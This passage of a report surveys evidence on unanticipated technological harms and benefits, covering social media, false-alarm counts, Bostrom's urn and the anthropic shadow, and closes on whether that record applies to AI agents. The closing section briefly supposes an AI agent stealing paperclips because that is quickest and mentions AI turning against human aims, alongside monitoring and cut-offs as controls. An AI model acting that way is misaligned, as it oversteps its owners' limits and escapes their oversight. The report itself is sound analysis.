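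Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents and had similar results. More than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms three months into the ban, some through fake accounts or a relative's account (Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact*, 2026). The government defended the law by comparing it to the minimum drinking age (iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*, 2026). Britain, France, Spain and several other countries are moving towards similar rules.

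These early figures concern use, and an effect on mental health will be hard to detect while so few children comply. If giving up social media improved a child's mental health by 0.25 standard deviations, the figure from the small trials, and 4.4 per cent of children gave it up, the average would improve by about 0.01 standard deviations, too little for an ordinary survey to detect. An unchanged average in Australia would therefore be poor evidence that social media is harmless.

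American courts have considered harm to individuals, which can occur whatever the average effect on teenagers. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. A New Mexico jury had reached a verdict in another case against Meta the day before (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). In June the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict, which rested on the platforms' addictive design (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies are appealing against the $6 million award (NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

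### Counting a disputed case

Social media is hard to classify in a record of unanticipated harms and benefits because major reviews of the evidence disagree. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on adolescents and social media, which shared less than 1 per cent of their sources and reached different conclusions. The classification could therefore depend on which report is used. Leaving social media out until researchers agree would also bias the record towards technologies whose effects are quick and obvious. Social media may be too broad a category to classify as a whole. In Latin America, the use of platforms built for keeping in touch is associated with greater happiness, while heavy use of platforms that run on algorithmic feeds is associated with less.

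Some of the evidence was also unavailable to the public for years. In 2020, for a study called Project Mercury, Meta and the research firm Nielsen asked a random group of users to stop using Facebook for a week. Those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the study, arguing that bad publicity about the company had biased the answers. An employee warned that keeping the results secret would resemble what tobacco companies had done. The public learned of the study in November 2025, through a lawsuit by American school districts.

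Meta's objection had some basis, since people who expect to feel better often say that they do, but that was a reason to run a better experiment. Allcott's trial, run the same year with Meta's cooperation, was much larger and found effects in the same direction. Meta had agreed that it could not block publication. If Meta already believed the Mercury results in 2020, it could have anticipated any harm its platforms did after that, though most parents still did not expect it.

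Technology companies constantly test different versions of their products on randomly chosen users. The British consortium suggested that regulators look into requiring companies to record users' mood or well-being in these tests and share the combined results, especially for children.

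## How lists of technological surprises are compiled

A technology may be missing from a list of surprises because experts disagree about it, as they do about social media. Other reasons for omission have even less to do with how important the surprise was. Someone chose the cases in each of the well-known lists, usually from things other people had already noticed and written down, so none of the lists is a random sample of new technologies.

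### How a surprise gets onto a list

Many compilers set out to prove a point. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* lists alarms about products of technology that its compilers thought groundless, while the European Environment Agency's collection consists of hazards that governments were slow to control. Asbestos is in both. The agency's collection covers the deaths it caused, and the council's review covers the alarm over asbestos in school buildings, which it considers needless. Someone who read only one of these lists could form a firm but one-sided opinion about new technology.

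Harms also have victims, who have a reason to document them. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, describes the American vaccination campaign of 1976. After a new swine flu infected twelve soldiers at an army base and one died, the government vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Doctors then found Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, at least five times as often among vaccinated people as among others. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation. The campaign also gave the country a nationwide system for tracking disease and prompted research into the syndrome, but Hansen and Tickner give no figure for the value of these benefits.

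Courts and parliaments also record harms more readily than benefits. Andrews notes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that a lawsuit usually requires evidence of harm, and that problems tend to reach legislators through headlines and organised campaigns. No such procedure exists for an unexpected improvement that makes a million people slightly better off.

People get used to benefits and stop seeing them as surprises. When the telephone was new, some feared that it would cause deafness and upset the social order. The sociologist Claude Fischer later studied three Californian communities and found that it had strengthened ties with people both near and far, according to *They Built What?!*, an article by the technology journalist Magid (2024). Hardly anyone would now list this as a surprise. People get used to losses too. In 1901 President Theodore Roosevelt had a police officer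 stop a 15-year-old from photographing him as he left church, but public figures now expect cameras everywhere. People probably stop noticing benefits more often than losses, since they go on complaining about what still hurts.

Failed technologies leave few records. Historians remember Edison's failed talking dolls largely because Edison made them. A product whose problems appear in the first month usually disappears, while one whose harm takes thirty years to emerge has time to spread and become notorious. Lists therefore make harmful surprises seem to take longer to emerge than they typically do. Mistaken alarms can also go unrecorded. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a fungal disease, southern corn leaf blight, to ruin much of the crop for a second year. The disease returned but did far less damage, and Hansen and Tickner found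 too little written about the episode to analyse it fully.

Finally, people can claim afterwards that nobody expected a result even when someone did, which adds false surprises to the record. Magid's admission that he missed the risks of connected computers is more credible than most such claims, because readers can check that his 1984 book on the subject does not discuss safety, security or privacy. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was obvious once it is known, removes real surprises from the record. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff spent much of his career studying it (Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment*).

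### The cases in "Late lessons from early warnings"

The European Environment Agency's first volume covers fourteen well-known hazards, chosen because their effects were understood well enough to judge how governments had dealt with them. This rule excluded benefits, as well as obscure or disputed harms. Most of the contributors had taken part in the events they described, which the editors disclosed. Joseph Farman, who reported the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on CFCs and related chemicals, and Peter Infante, who wrote on benzene, had done the first study to follow a group of exposed workers. Such contributors know the details unusually well, but they are also likely to have long thought that the authorities were too slow.

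The editors asked representatives of industry for examples of unnecessary precautions, and some pointed to the ACSH list of about 25. When the editors asked for the strongest half-dozen, nobody supplied them. The editors inferred that the examples were weak. That may be right, but companies also had little reason to write an unpaid chapter for a book in favour of precaution.

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which draws conclusions from the fourteen cases, reports that in many of them adequate information about the hazard existed well before regulators acted. Short-term economic and political pressures led decision-makers to ignore even "loud and late" warnings about asbestos, PCBs (a group of industrial chemicals), sulphur dioxide and pollution of the Great Lakes. Animal tests in 1937 had given reason to worry about PCBs. In the 1960s a British committee anticipated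 many of the later problems with feeding antibiotics to livestock.

Fewer of the cases were true surprises. They included CFCs, until 1974, and diethylstilboestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed in pregnancy and that harmed the children of the women who took it. The chapter also separates "institutional ignorance", where somebody had the information but the decision-makers did not, from "societal ignorance", where nobody had it. An official who says that nobody knew may be describing only institutional ignorance. During Britain's epidemic of mad cow disease (BSE), the government reassured the public that there was no evidence of harm when researchers were not looking for any. Vets identified the disease in 1986, but research on whether cows passed it to their calves began only in 1989, and eventually showed that they did.

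Most entries in the collection are therefore unheeded warnings, so it would be poor evidence about unanticipated consequences even if it included benefits. The finding about early warnings is also partly a product of the method, because the editors asked every contributor to date the warnings and arranged the chapters by the date of the first one. A hazard that nobody had warned about would have been awkward to include.

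Warnings before most disasters do not show that warnings are reliable. Suppose critics warn about 80 of every 100 new chemicals, ten of the 100 prove harmful, and the critics are no better than chance at picking them. They will have warned about roughly eight of the ten harmful chemicals and 72 of the 90 harmless ones, but a list of disasters would leave out the harmless ones.

### Eighty-eight supposed false alarms

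In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation, to find out how common false alarms are. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases met this test. Hansen and Tickner retold the study in the agency's second volume.

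| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

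Regulators required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that the mechanism does not operate in humans. The other three genuine false alarms were swine flu, corn leaf blight and the slow approval of irradiated food. For irradiated food, Hansen and Tickner considered only the risk to people who eat it.

The count's best-known critic, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, objected in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that the criteria can label a risk as real when nobody has demonstrated any harm. They treated the cautious upper limits that regulators assume for safety as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as causes. Evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it was enough to classify a risk as real, but classifying it as a false alarm required confidence that there was no harm. Such confidence is very hard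 to obtain. At the time, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. The count of four false alarms is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate.

Some verdicts on the list are doubtful, and they may either overstate or understate the risk. The list counts monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that the FDA considers safe, as a real risk. It counts the link between BSE and its human form as unsettled, although the European Environment Agency's first volume treats BSE as one of its hazards. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and they published the whole list so that anyone could do so. They are still confident that genuine false alarms are rare.

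How rare false alarms are depends on which cases are counted. Four of the 88 cases were false alarms, or 5 per cent, but that total includes 32 unsettled cases. Among the cases with a clear answer, 28 were real risks and four were false alarms, a rate of one in eight. An estimate of how often warnings prove wrong, rather than how often regulators overreact, should also include the eleven alarms that never led to a rule, such as the MMR scare, which caused many British parents to refuse the vaccine. If all eleven were mistaken, the share would be 15 in 43, or 35 per cent. That is somewhat too high, because one of the eleven, the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device, injured many women.

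The sociologist Allan Mazur reached a similar figure with a different method. He reviewed 31 public alarms about health from 1948 to 1971 and judged 18 valid and 13, or 42 per cent, invalid (Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*). He took the alarms from earlier work by Edward Lawless, whose team had started with more than 200 episodes from the popular news and kept 45 without following any criteria closely. Warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government agent or a citizens' group. The amount of publicity a warning received made no difference to whether it was right.

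The reasoning behind a warning may not show whether the warning is right. Mazur's *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?* (1996) compares two American protest movements of the 1950s, a left-wing one against fallout from nuclear tests and a right-wing one against fluoride in drinking water. Both objected to involuntary, long-term exposure to small amounts of something known to be dangerous in large amounts. The fear of radiation was well founded. Harrison Martland, a doctor who had studied women who painted watch dials with radium, had warned about tiny doses since 1925, but other doctors kept using X-rays to treat acne and infected tonsils. The fear of fluoride has mostly not been borne out at the usual dose of about one part per million, though a US government review in 2024 linked levels above 1.5 parts per million to lower IQ in children. Mazur still thinks fluoride's opponents were sensible,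 because health officials had very little evidence of safety when they endorsed fluoridation in 1951.

Hansen and Tickner also claim that false alarms are few compared with neglected hazards, which is harder to support. Most of their 88 cases came from four critics of regulation, so needless rules that nobody complained about are missing. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *More late lessons from early warnings* notes that a decision that helps or harms some people also prevents other benefits and harms, perhaps to different people. Nobody can list the uses people would have found for a banned product. Hansen and Tickner suggest that mistakes can be corrected quickly, but some are not. Congress did not drop the saccharin label until 2000.

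### Panics about new media

The longest list of alarms that came to little concerns new ways of communicating. Magid's examples include a 1474 petition by scribes in Genoa to outlaw the printing press, and worries that the telegraph's constant stream of news would make people mentally ill. In 1941 an American paediatrician who had studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. People similarly feared that train journeys would drive passengers insane.

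These alarms give some reason to doubt the next one, but less than the length of the list suggests. People call an alarm a "panic" only when they think it was mistaken, much as they call a discovery serendipity only when it is useful. Early warnings that proved right are recorded in books about hazards instead. Some alarms are also judged mistaken mainly because people stopped worrying, but that is not evidence that radio, for example, did children no harm. Several of Magid's examples were accurate. Lamplighters, for instance, did lose their jobs to electric light.

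A warning can also be right about the technology but wrong about the danger. Magid's 1994 guide to children's online safety concentrated on risks that turned out to be rare and left out others that later affected far more children. None of his early work mentioned cyberbullying. Hopes can be mistaken in the same way. An 1858 book on the telegraph declared that old prejudices and hostilities between nations could not survive it. People seldom compile separate lists of such failed hopes.

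### What unequal recording does to a count

If compilers record harms and benefits at different rates, their list will misstate the proportion of each. Suppose new technologies have produced 500 harmful surprises and 500 beneficial ones. If compilers record 60 per cent of the harms and 20 per cent of the benefits, the list will contain 300 harms and 100 benefits. It will be 75 per cent harms, although the true share is 50 per cent. If the two rates are swapped, only 25 per cent of the list will be harms. A larger sample would not correct this, because the same recording rates would give the same percentages.

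In general, the ratio of harms to benefits on a list equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the recording rates:

listed harms ÷ listed benefits = (true harms ÷ true benefits) × (recording rate for harms ÷ recording rate for benefits)

A reader can therefore work backwards from a list only by assuming something about the rates. The table shows the results for a list that is 75 per cent harms.

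| Harms recorded | Benefits recorded | True share of harms |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 25% |
| 60% | 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 75% |
| 20% | 60% | 90% |

The same list could arise whether three in four surprises are good or nine in ten are bad. The agency's collection cannot be corrected, because it excludes benefits by design.

Recording rates for harms and benefits probably differ less when the surprises are very large, since historians are unlikely to overlook the ozone hole or penicillin. If compilers record 90 per cent of large harms and 80 per cent of large benefits, harms will make up 53 per cent of the list even when the two are equally common. A list limited to large events should therefore be less distorted, though it answers a narrower question. Even large benefits can go unrecorded when nobody pays to test for them, as with new uses for old drugs.

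Comparing two lists can help estimate what share of surprises each one includes. Suppose two people independently compile lists of harms, one with 60 and the other with 50, and 30 harms appear on both. The second list includes half of the first list's 60, which suggests it includes about half of all harms, so the total is about 100. The same method would work for benefits. But compilers read one another's work and repeat the famous cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

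### What a better sample would look like

Researchers who study regulation have tried choosing their cases before looking at the results. Writers had long argued about whether Europe or the United States was more cautious, usually on the basis of a few prominent cases. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) instead listed almost 3,000 risks, picked 100 at random, and scored how strictly each side regulated them in every year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference in the average scores across the 100 risks. Because a list of risks contains no benefits, their method could not show whether surprises are more often harmful or beneficial.

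A researcher compiling a list of surprises could start from a register that includes failures, such as all the products that firms put on sale in certain years, and draw 200 at random. One person would write down what each firm expected, using only documents from before the launch. Others would then spend equal time looking for unexpected harms and unexpected benefits, over the same period for every product. They would also report how many products had no surprises, a figure missing from collections of famous cases. The records of drug approvals and pest-control releases come closest to meeting these conditions.

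A random sample of technologies would measure ordinary surprises well but often miss catastrophes. If one technology in 1,000 did damage on the scale of CFCs, a sample of 200 would miss every such technology about 82 per cent of the time. Researchers would therefore also need a separate, exhaustive search for the largest harms and benefits.

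## The cases compared: counts, size and irreversible harm

Nobody has searched a random sample of new technologies for unanticipated harms and benefits, so the best evidence is a set of well-documented cases, which differ in important ways.

| Case | Expected use | Prior warning | Surprise | Time to recognition | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Stop engine knock | Yes, 1922–25 | Harm, largely foreseen | 56 years, to the study of children's teeth | Emissions yes, lost IQ no |
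| CFCs | Safe refrigerant | None until 1974 | Harm | About 45 years | Slowly, by about 2066 |
| Penicillin | Laboratory aid, perhaps an antiseptic | Some hope, 1929 | Benefit | 12 years | Resistance erodes it |
| Phonograph | Dictation | Music predicted but underrated | Benefit | 12 years | Yes |
| Telephone | Short practical messages | Companies knew of the gossip but disliked it | Benefit | About 45 years | Yes |
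| Cotton gin | Clean cotton | None known | Harm | Unclear | Not for the people enslaved |
| Antibiotics | Cure infections | Yes, 1945 | Harm (resistance) | A few years | Partly |
| Thalidomide | Sedative | In part, from nerve damage | Harm, then benefit | 4 years, then 8 | Sales yes, injuries no |
| Rosy wolfsnail | Kill a crop pest | Yes, from snail specialists | Harm | About 6 years on Tahiti | No |
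| Three Mile Island | Generate electricity | Yes, 1977–78 | Harm | Hours | Reactor lost, little harm outside |
| Social media | Keep friends in touch | Some, from 1998 | Disputed | Disputed | Hard for one user alone |

The times run from first use to the first solid evidence of the effect, and some are judgement calls. The time for leaded petrol would be one or two years instead of 56 if the factory deaths of 1924 counted as recognition of the harm.

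In five of the seven clearly harmful cases, somebody had warned of at least part of the danger. Testing before release helped only when it covered the right harm, and the toxicity tests on CFCs did not. Being able to recall a technology did more to limit the damage. The makers of thalidomide withdrew it from most countries within five years, but the wolfsnail kept breeding after its release. CFCs fall in between, because factories could stop making them but nobody could collect the gas already in the air.

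The faster a technology spreads, the more people are affected by a delay in recognising its harms. If the number of users doubles every year, a harm that takes ten years to recognise will reach 32 times as many people as one that takes five. Thalidomide was sold in 46 countries, while the phonograph took more than a decade to find its main market.

### Count and size

By count, most of the cases researchers have measured are close to even or favourable. For new American drugs, serious safety events slightly outnumbered new approved uses. About 1 per cent of the species released to control weeds are known to have done serious damage, but that figure leaves out unexpected benefits, so it cannot be used to compare the two. Large construction projects did worse, because they went over budget and delivered fewer benefits than expected.

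A few cases dominate both the harms and the benefits by size. Antibiotics probably prevent between 2 and 10 million deaths a year. The UN credits the end of leaded petrol with preventing 1.2 million deaths a year, and antibiotic resistance causes 1.14 million. On these rough figures, the largest unanticipated benefit outweighs the largest harms in lives. This comparison credits every antibiotic to Fleming's chance discovery, including some that chemists found through planned searches, and it leaves out harms that death counts miss, such as the expansion of cotton slavery.

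How long an effect lasts matters as much as its yearly size. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 unit a year for 50 years, and a harm of 4 units a year that people notice and stop after 10. The benefit adds up to 50 and the harm to 40. If nobody can stop the harm, it adds up to 200 over the same 50 years. People tend to keep useful inventions and drop harmful ones, so benefits tend to add up over more years than harms, except where the harm is irreversible.

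Some gains are just as permanent. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it, and the last natural infection occurred in 1977. Edward Jenner, who introduced the vaccine, predicted in 1801 that it would wipe out the disease, so eradication counts toward technology's net effect but not as an unanticipated benefit. Since the 1970s doctors have also used BCG, a tuberculosis vaccine, to treat early bladder cancer, which is a smaller benefit but an unanticipated one.

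Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* when a handful of cases make up most of the total. The average of a sample from such a distribution can be far too high or far too low. Suppose that 999 technologies in 1,000 bring surprises worth +5 each, and that one in 1,000 does damage worth −10,000. The true average is about −5. Most samples of 200 technologies will include no disasters and average +5. Most of the rest will include exactly one and average about −45. No sample of this size will have an average close to the true one. If the rare technology instead brings a great benefit and the others do slight harm, researchers will usually miss the benefit and occasionally exaggerate it.

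The record of industrial chemicals is a sample of this kind. Its average would be far worse if manufacturers had happened to choose bromine instead of chlorine.

### Bostrom's urn

A harm could in principle be so large that no number of benefits would make up for it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, since a technology cannot be un-invented. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom considers the effect of the balls drawn so far overwhelmingly positive, and attributes the absence of a black one to luck rather than care.

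Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people. Leaded petrol, at 1.2 million deaths a year, would have taken a thousand years to kill that many. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

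The paper describes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball:

- It makes mass destruction easy, as if anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.
- It gives powerful states a strong reason to use destructive weapons, for example by letting whoever strikes first escape retaliation.
- It leads a great many people to do slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe, as global warming might have done if the climate were several times more sensitive.
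- It carries a hidden risk, so that people cause the disaster by accident.

Only the hidden risk is sure to produce an unanticipated consequence, because in the other cases people might see the danger and still fail to stop it.

Bostrom uses the history of nuclear weapons as evidence that experts can overlook such a risk. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. In 1954 American scientists expected a new hydrogen bomb, tested as Castle Bravo, to yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom calls it lucky that the scientists made their mistake in the yield calculation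 and not the atmospheric one. The example shows that careful people make large errors, but the yield was easier to get wrong than whether the atmosphere would ignite.

Critics have disputed several parts of Bostrom's argument. The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive and has seen no data series that shows it. Anders Sandberg, a researcher whom Hanson quotes, found no strong trend either, partly because the heaviest weapons need large support teams. This is good evidence against a gradual trend, but a black ball could be a sudden jump in destructive power. The forum essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, but Bostrom's argument requires only a few. If one person in ten million wanted to, there would be about 800 of them.

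Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that the technologies drawn from Bostrom's urn affect one another. A cheap and effective vaccine makes a later engineered virus less dangerous, so some white balls (beneficial technologies) are antidotes to black ones (catastrophic technologies). If every black ball has an antidote, people should draw faster and from more places at once, because the antidote is then more likely to arrive in time. Tabarrok adds that the global surveillance state Bostrom describes would be dangerous, since states have committed the worst massacres in history.

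The case for developing technology faster depends on dangers and remedies speeding up together. Scientists discovered the danger of CFCs more than forty years after the product appeared, and nothing suggests that atmospheric chemists would have worked twice as fast if the industry had grown twice as fast. Speed also does not help if a technology's first use destroys everything.

It is also hard to decide how much weight to give a tiny chance of an enormous harm. Multiplying the probability by the harm can make almost any speculative danger look urgent, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) proposes that before acting on such a product, people need at least a defensible lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the harm, and a survey of other dangers that score as high. The survey matters most here, because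 a surveillance state with its own small chance of catastrophe would also score highly.

### What two hundred safe inventions prove

Surgeons face a small version of this problem when an operation has gone well every time so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give a simple rule for it. If a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3 ÷ *n*. The rule comes from asking how large the probability *p* could be before a clean record became a one-in-twenty fluke:

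(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Suppose people have introduced 200 major technologies and none has ended civilisation. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the risk from each technology is then about 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5 per cent. At that risk, the next 200 technologies would have a 95 per cent chance of including one that ends civilisation. The chance is about the same for any number of technologies, so the fact that none has ended civilisation so far cannot rule out near-certain ruin over the same number of future technologies.

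The physicist Adrian Kent made a similar point in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, about fears that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions on the Moon, which has survived for billions of years. Its survival would be astronomically unlikely if a catastrophe at the collider were nearly certain. But on the most cautious official calculation, the Moon would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving if the collider's chance of causing a catastrophe were one in 10,000. With eight billion people on Earth, a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to 800,000 expected deaths.

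The forum post *A toy model for technological existential risk* attempts a best estimate rather than an upper limit. It uses Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible value of the risk as equally likely before any draws. After *n* safe draws, the chance of at least one black ball in the next *m* is *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1). The post takes a black ball to mean extinction and tries four ways of counting draws.

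| What counts as one draw | Draws so far | Draws in the next century | Chance of a black ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| A year in the past 250 | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| A year of one person's life, since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
| $1 billion of world output, since 1750 | 3.9 million | 37.6 million | 90% |

The result depends almost entirely on the ratio of future draws to past ones, and therefore on whether invention is speeding up. The record of safe technologies doesn't determine which row is right.

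The starting assumption matters just as much. After 200 safe technologies, Laplace's rule gives a 50 per cent chance of at least one disaster in the next 200. From the same record, someone who starts with an even chance that the urn contains no black balls, and otherwise applies Laplace's rule, gets 0.25 per cent. Someone who starts with even odds between a safe urn and a risk of one in 1,000 per technology gets 8 per cent.

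The 3 ÷ *n* rule also assumes that every technology is equally risky, but nuclear weapons are riskier than bicycles. If only ten of the 200 could conceivably have ended civilisation, the other 190 provide no evidence about the risk from such technologies, and the exact formula for ten safe cases gives an upper limit of 26 per cent each. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) gives a reason to expect unequal risks. Dangerous weapons are seldom found by chance, because people with a better understanding of nature look for them. A long run without accidental catastrophe is therefore weak evidence about the risk from deliberate searches for weapons.

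Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there. But anyone who learned enough chemistry to make some oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread across the sands, because burning magnesium can take the oxygen it needs from carbon dioxide. The inhabitants could have made thousands of safe inventions before then and have no reason to suspect the danger.

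The rule also assumes that the technologies are independent tests. If the 200 technologies were safe for a shared reason, such as slow spread, they amount to fewer separate tests. If they counted as only 20, the limit would be 14 per cent. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim discusses how growing complexity could make the whole system fragile without any single black ball, a danger that counting technologies one by one would miss.

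People can correct their estimate of an ordinary harm's probability after the first case. *First time seeing a rare event* shows that one event in *n* trials raises the upper limit on the probability from about 3 ÷ *n* to 4.7 ÷ *n*. For 200 technologies, that is a rise from 1.5 to 2.4 per cent. A harm that ends civilisation may leave nobody to correct the estimate.

### Histories that nobody could record

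The historical record cannot include an event that wiped out all life on Earth, because no one would be left to record it. Some researchers conclude that our survival is weak evidence of how common such events are. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Bostrom wrote that our survival does not seem to rule out that a typical region of space is sterilised every 10,000 years and that our planet has been extremely lucky. They instead used the Earth's late formation as evidence that such catastrophes are rare, since most observers would live on planets that formed early if they were frequent.

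Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom later called the unobservable histories the *anthropic shadow*, and argued that it leads people to underestimate some risks. Their example is a supervolcano that has an even chance of erupting in each period, with nine in ten eruptions killing everyone. In 100 periods that begin with life on Earth, 50 would have no eruption, 45 would have a fatal one, and five would have one that life survived. Survivors can only look back on the 55 periods without a fatal eruption, so they see eruptions in one period in 11. The true chance, one in two, is 5.5 times as high.

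Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion, because it leaves out how unlikely survival would be if eruptions were that common. For a planet where life has survived 22 periods and two eruptions, this means comparing a one-in-two chance of eruption per period with a one-in-11 chance.

| Evidence | Chance it favours | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 22 periods | One in 11 | 79,000 to 1 |
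| Given survival, there were only two eruptions | One in two | 15 to 1 |
| Both together | One in 11 | 5,200 to 1 |

The combined odds are the same as those for a coin that lands heads twice in 22 throws, so the observed rate is a fair guide.

People disagree about whether the first row counts as evidence, since anyone who asks the question must have survived. Those who think it does not count compare survivors to someone fishing with a wide-meshed net, who can't learn about small fish from a catch of large ones. Thomas replies that what matters is the evidence people have, not whether they could have had different evidence. A Martian who faced no danger and learned the history of the Earth would treat the long survival of life as a sign that fatal eruptions are rare. Someone on Earth has the same information, except that they know they are on Earth and not the Martian, which has no bearing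 on volcanoes.

This argument seems right, though Thomas expects continued controversy over the step that says how people should assign probabilities before they know who they are, when the number of people depends on chance. *Anthropically blind* also rejects the anthropic shadow, while *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (akarlin, 2025) still relies on it.

The anthropic shadow matters less for technology than for asteroids and volcanoes, because most of the disasters in Bostrom's definition would leave survivors to record them. An event that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave about seven billion. Accepting Thomas's argument restores the upper limit of 1.5 per cent per technology on the risk of extinction, but does not lower it.

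A more ordinary kind of survivorship does affect the historical record. Bostrom knows of no civilisation destroyed by its own inventions, but he suggests that the European inventions behind ocean travel and conquest were in effect a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, who had not invented them. Most of the written history of these inventions comes from the societies that gained from them.

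## Whether the record applies to AI agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using a computer much as a person would. None of the cases so far involved one, so they are a guide to AI only if agents belong in the same reference class as pills, insects and power stations.

People who disagree about whether the record applies to AI agents often disagree more about history than about software. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces much of the dispute over AI's future to assumptions about how technology develops in the long run. Such assumptions can mislead. In the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would become infinitely fast by 2025. Apart from the fit of the curve, he had little reason to expect the pattern to continue.

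### The case for using the record

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that the record applies to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI's effects to be large but to take decades, because a new method changes little until companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations rearrange their work. American factories, for example, gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after the first central power station opened, until owners redesigned their buildings around it.

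Failures also slow adoption. A tool that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One clue it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which does not help a doctor who has not yet noticed the illness.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the same caution protects against catastrophe, because a system has to work well in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot sent out for paperclips stole them because that was quickest, its owners would shut it down long before it ran a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor limiting what each system can access, monitoring it, and adding automatic cut-offs, as engineers do in other fields.

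They offer no historical rate of disaster, however, and argue that AI risk has "no useful reference class". They also call the chance of AI systems turning catastrophically against human aims speculative, meaning that research may yet show it to be zero. They can consistently use history to judge the speed of adoption but not the risk of catastrophe, because many general-purpose technologies have spread and none has pursued aims of its own. But if they are right, history cannot support any estimate of that risk, whether high or low.

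### How much comfort "normal" gives

In the reply introduced at the start of this report, David Manheim accepts that AI may be a normal technology but disputes that this is good news, since farming and industry harmed whole generations before they helped. He suggests that vaccines and sanitation helped people immediately because they were directly aimed at improving health. Technologies that change production or coordination give power to groups, and the groups that are already powerful usually gain most. On this account, AI's early benefits are weak evidence of what will follow, since farming also had an early benefit in providing more food.

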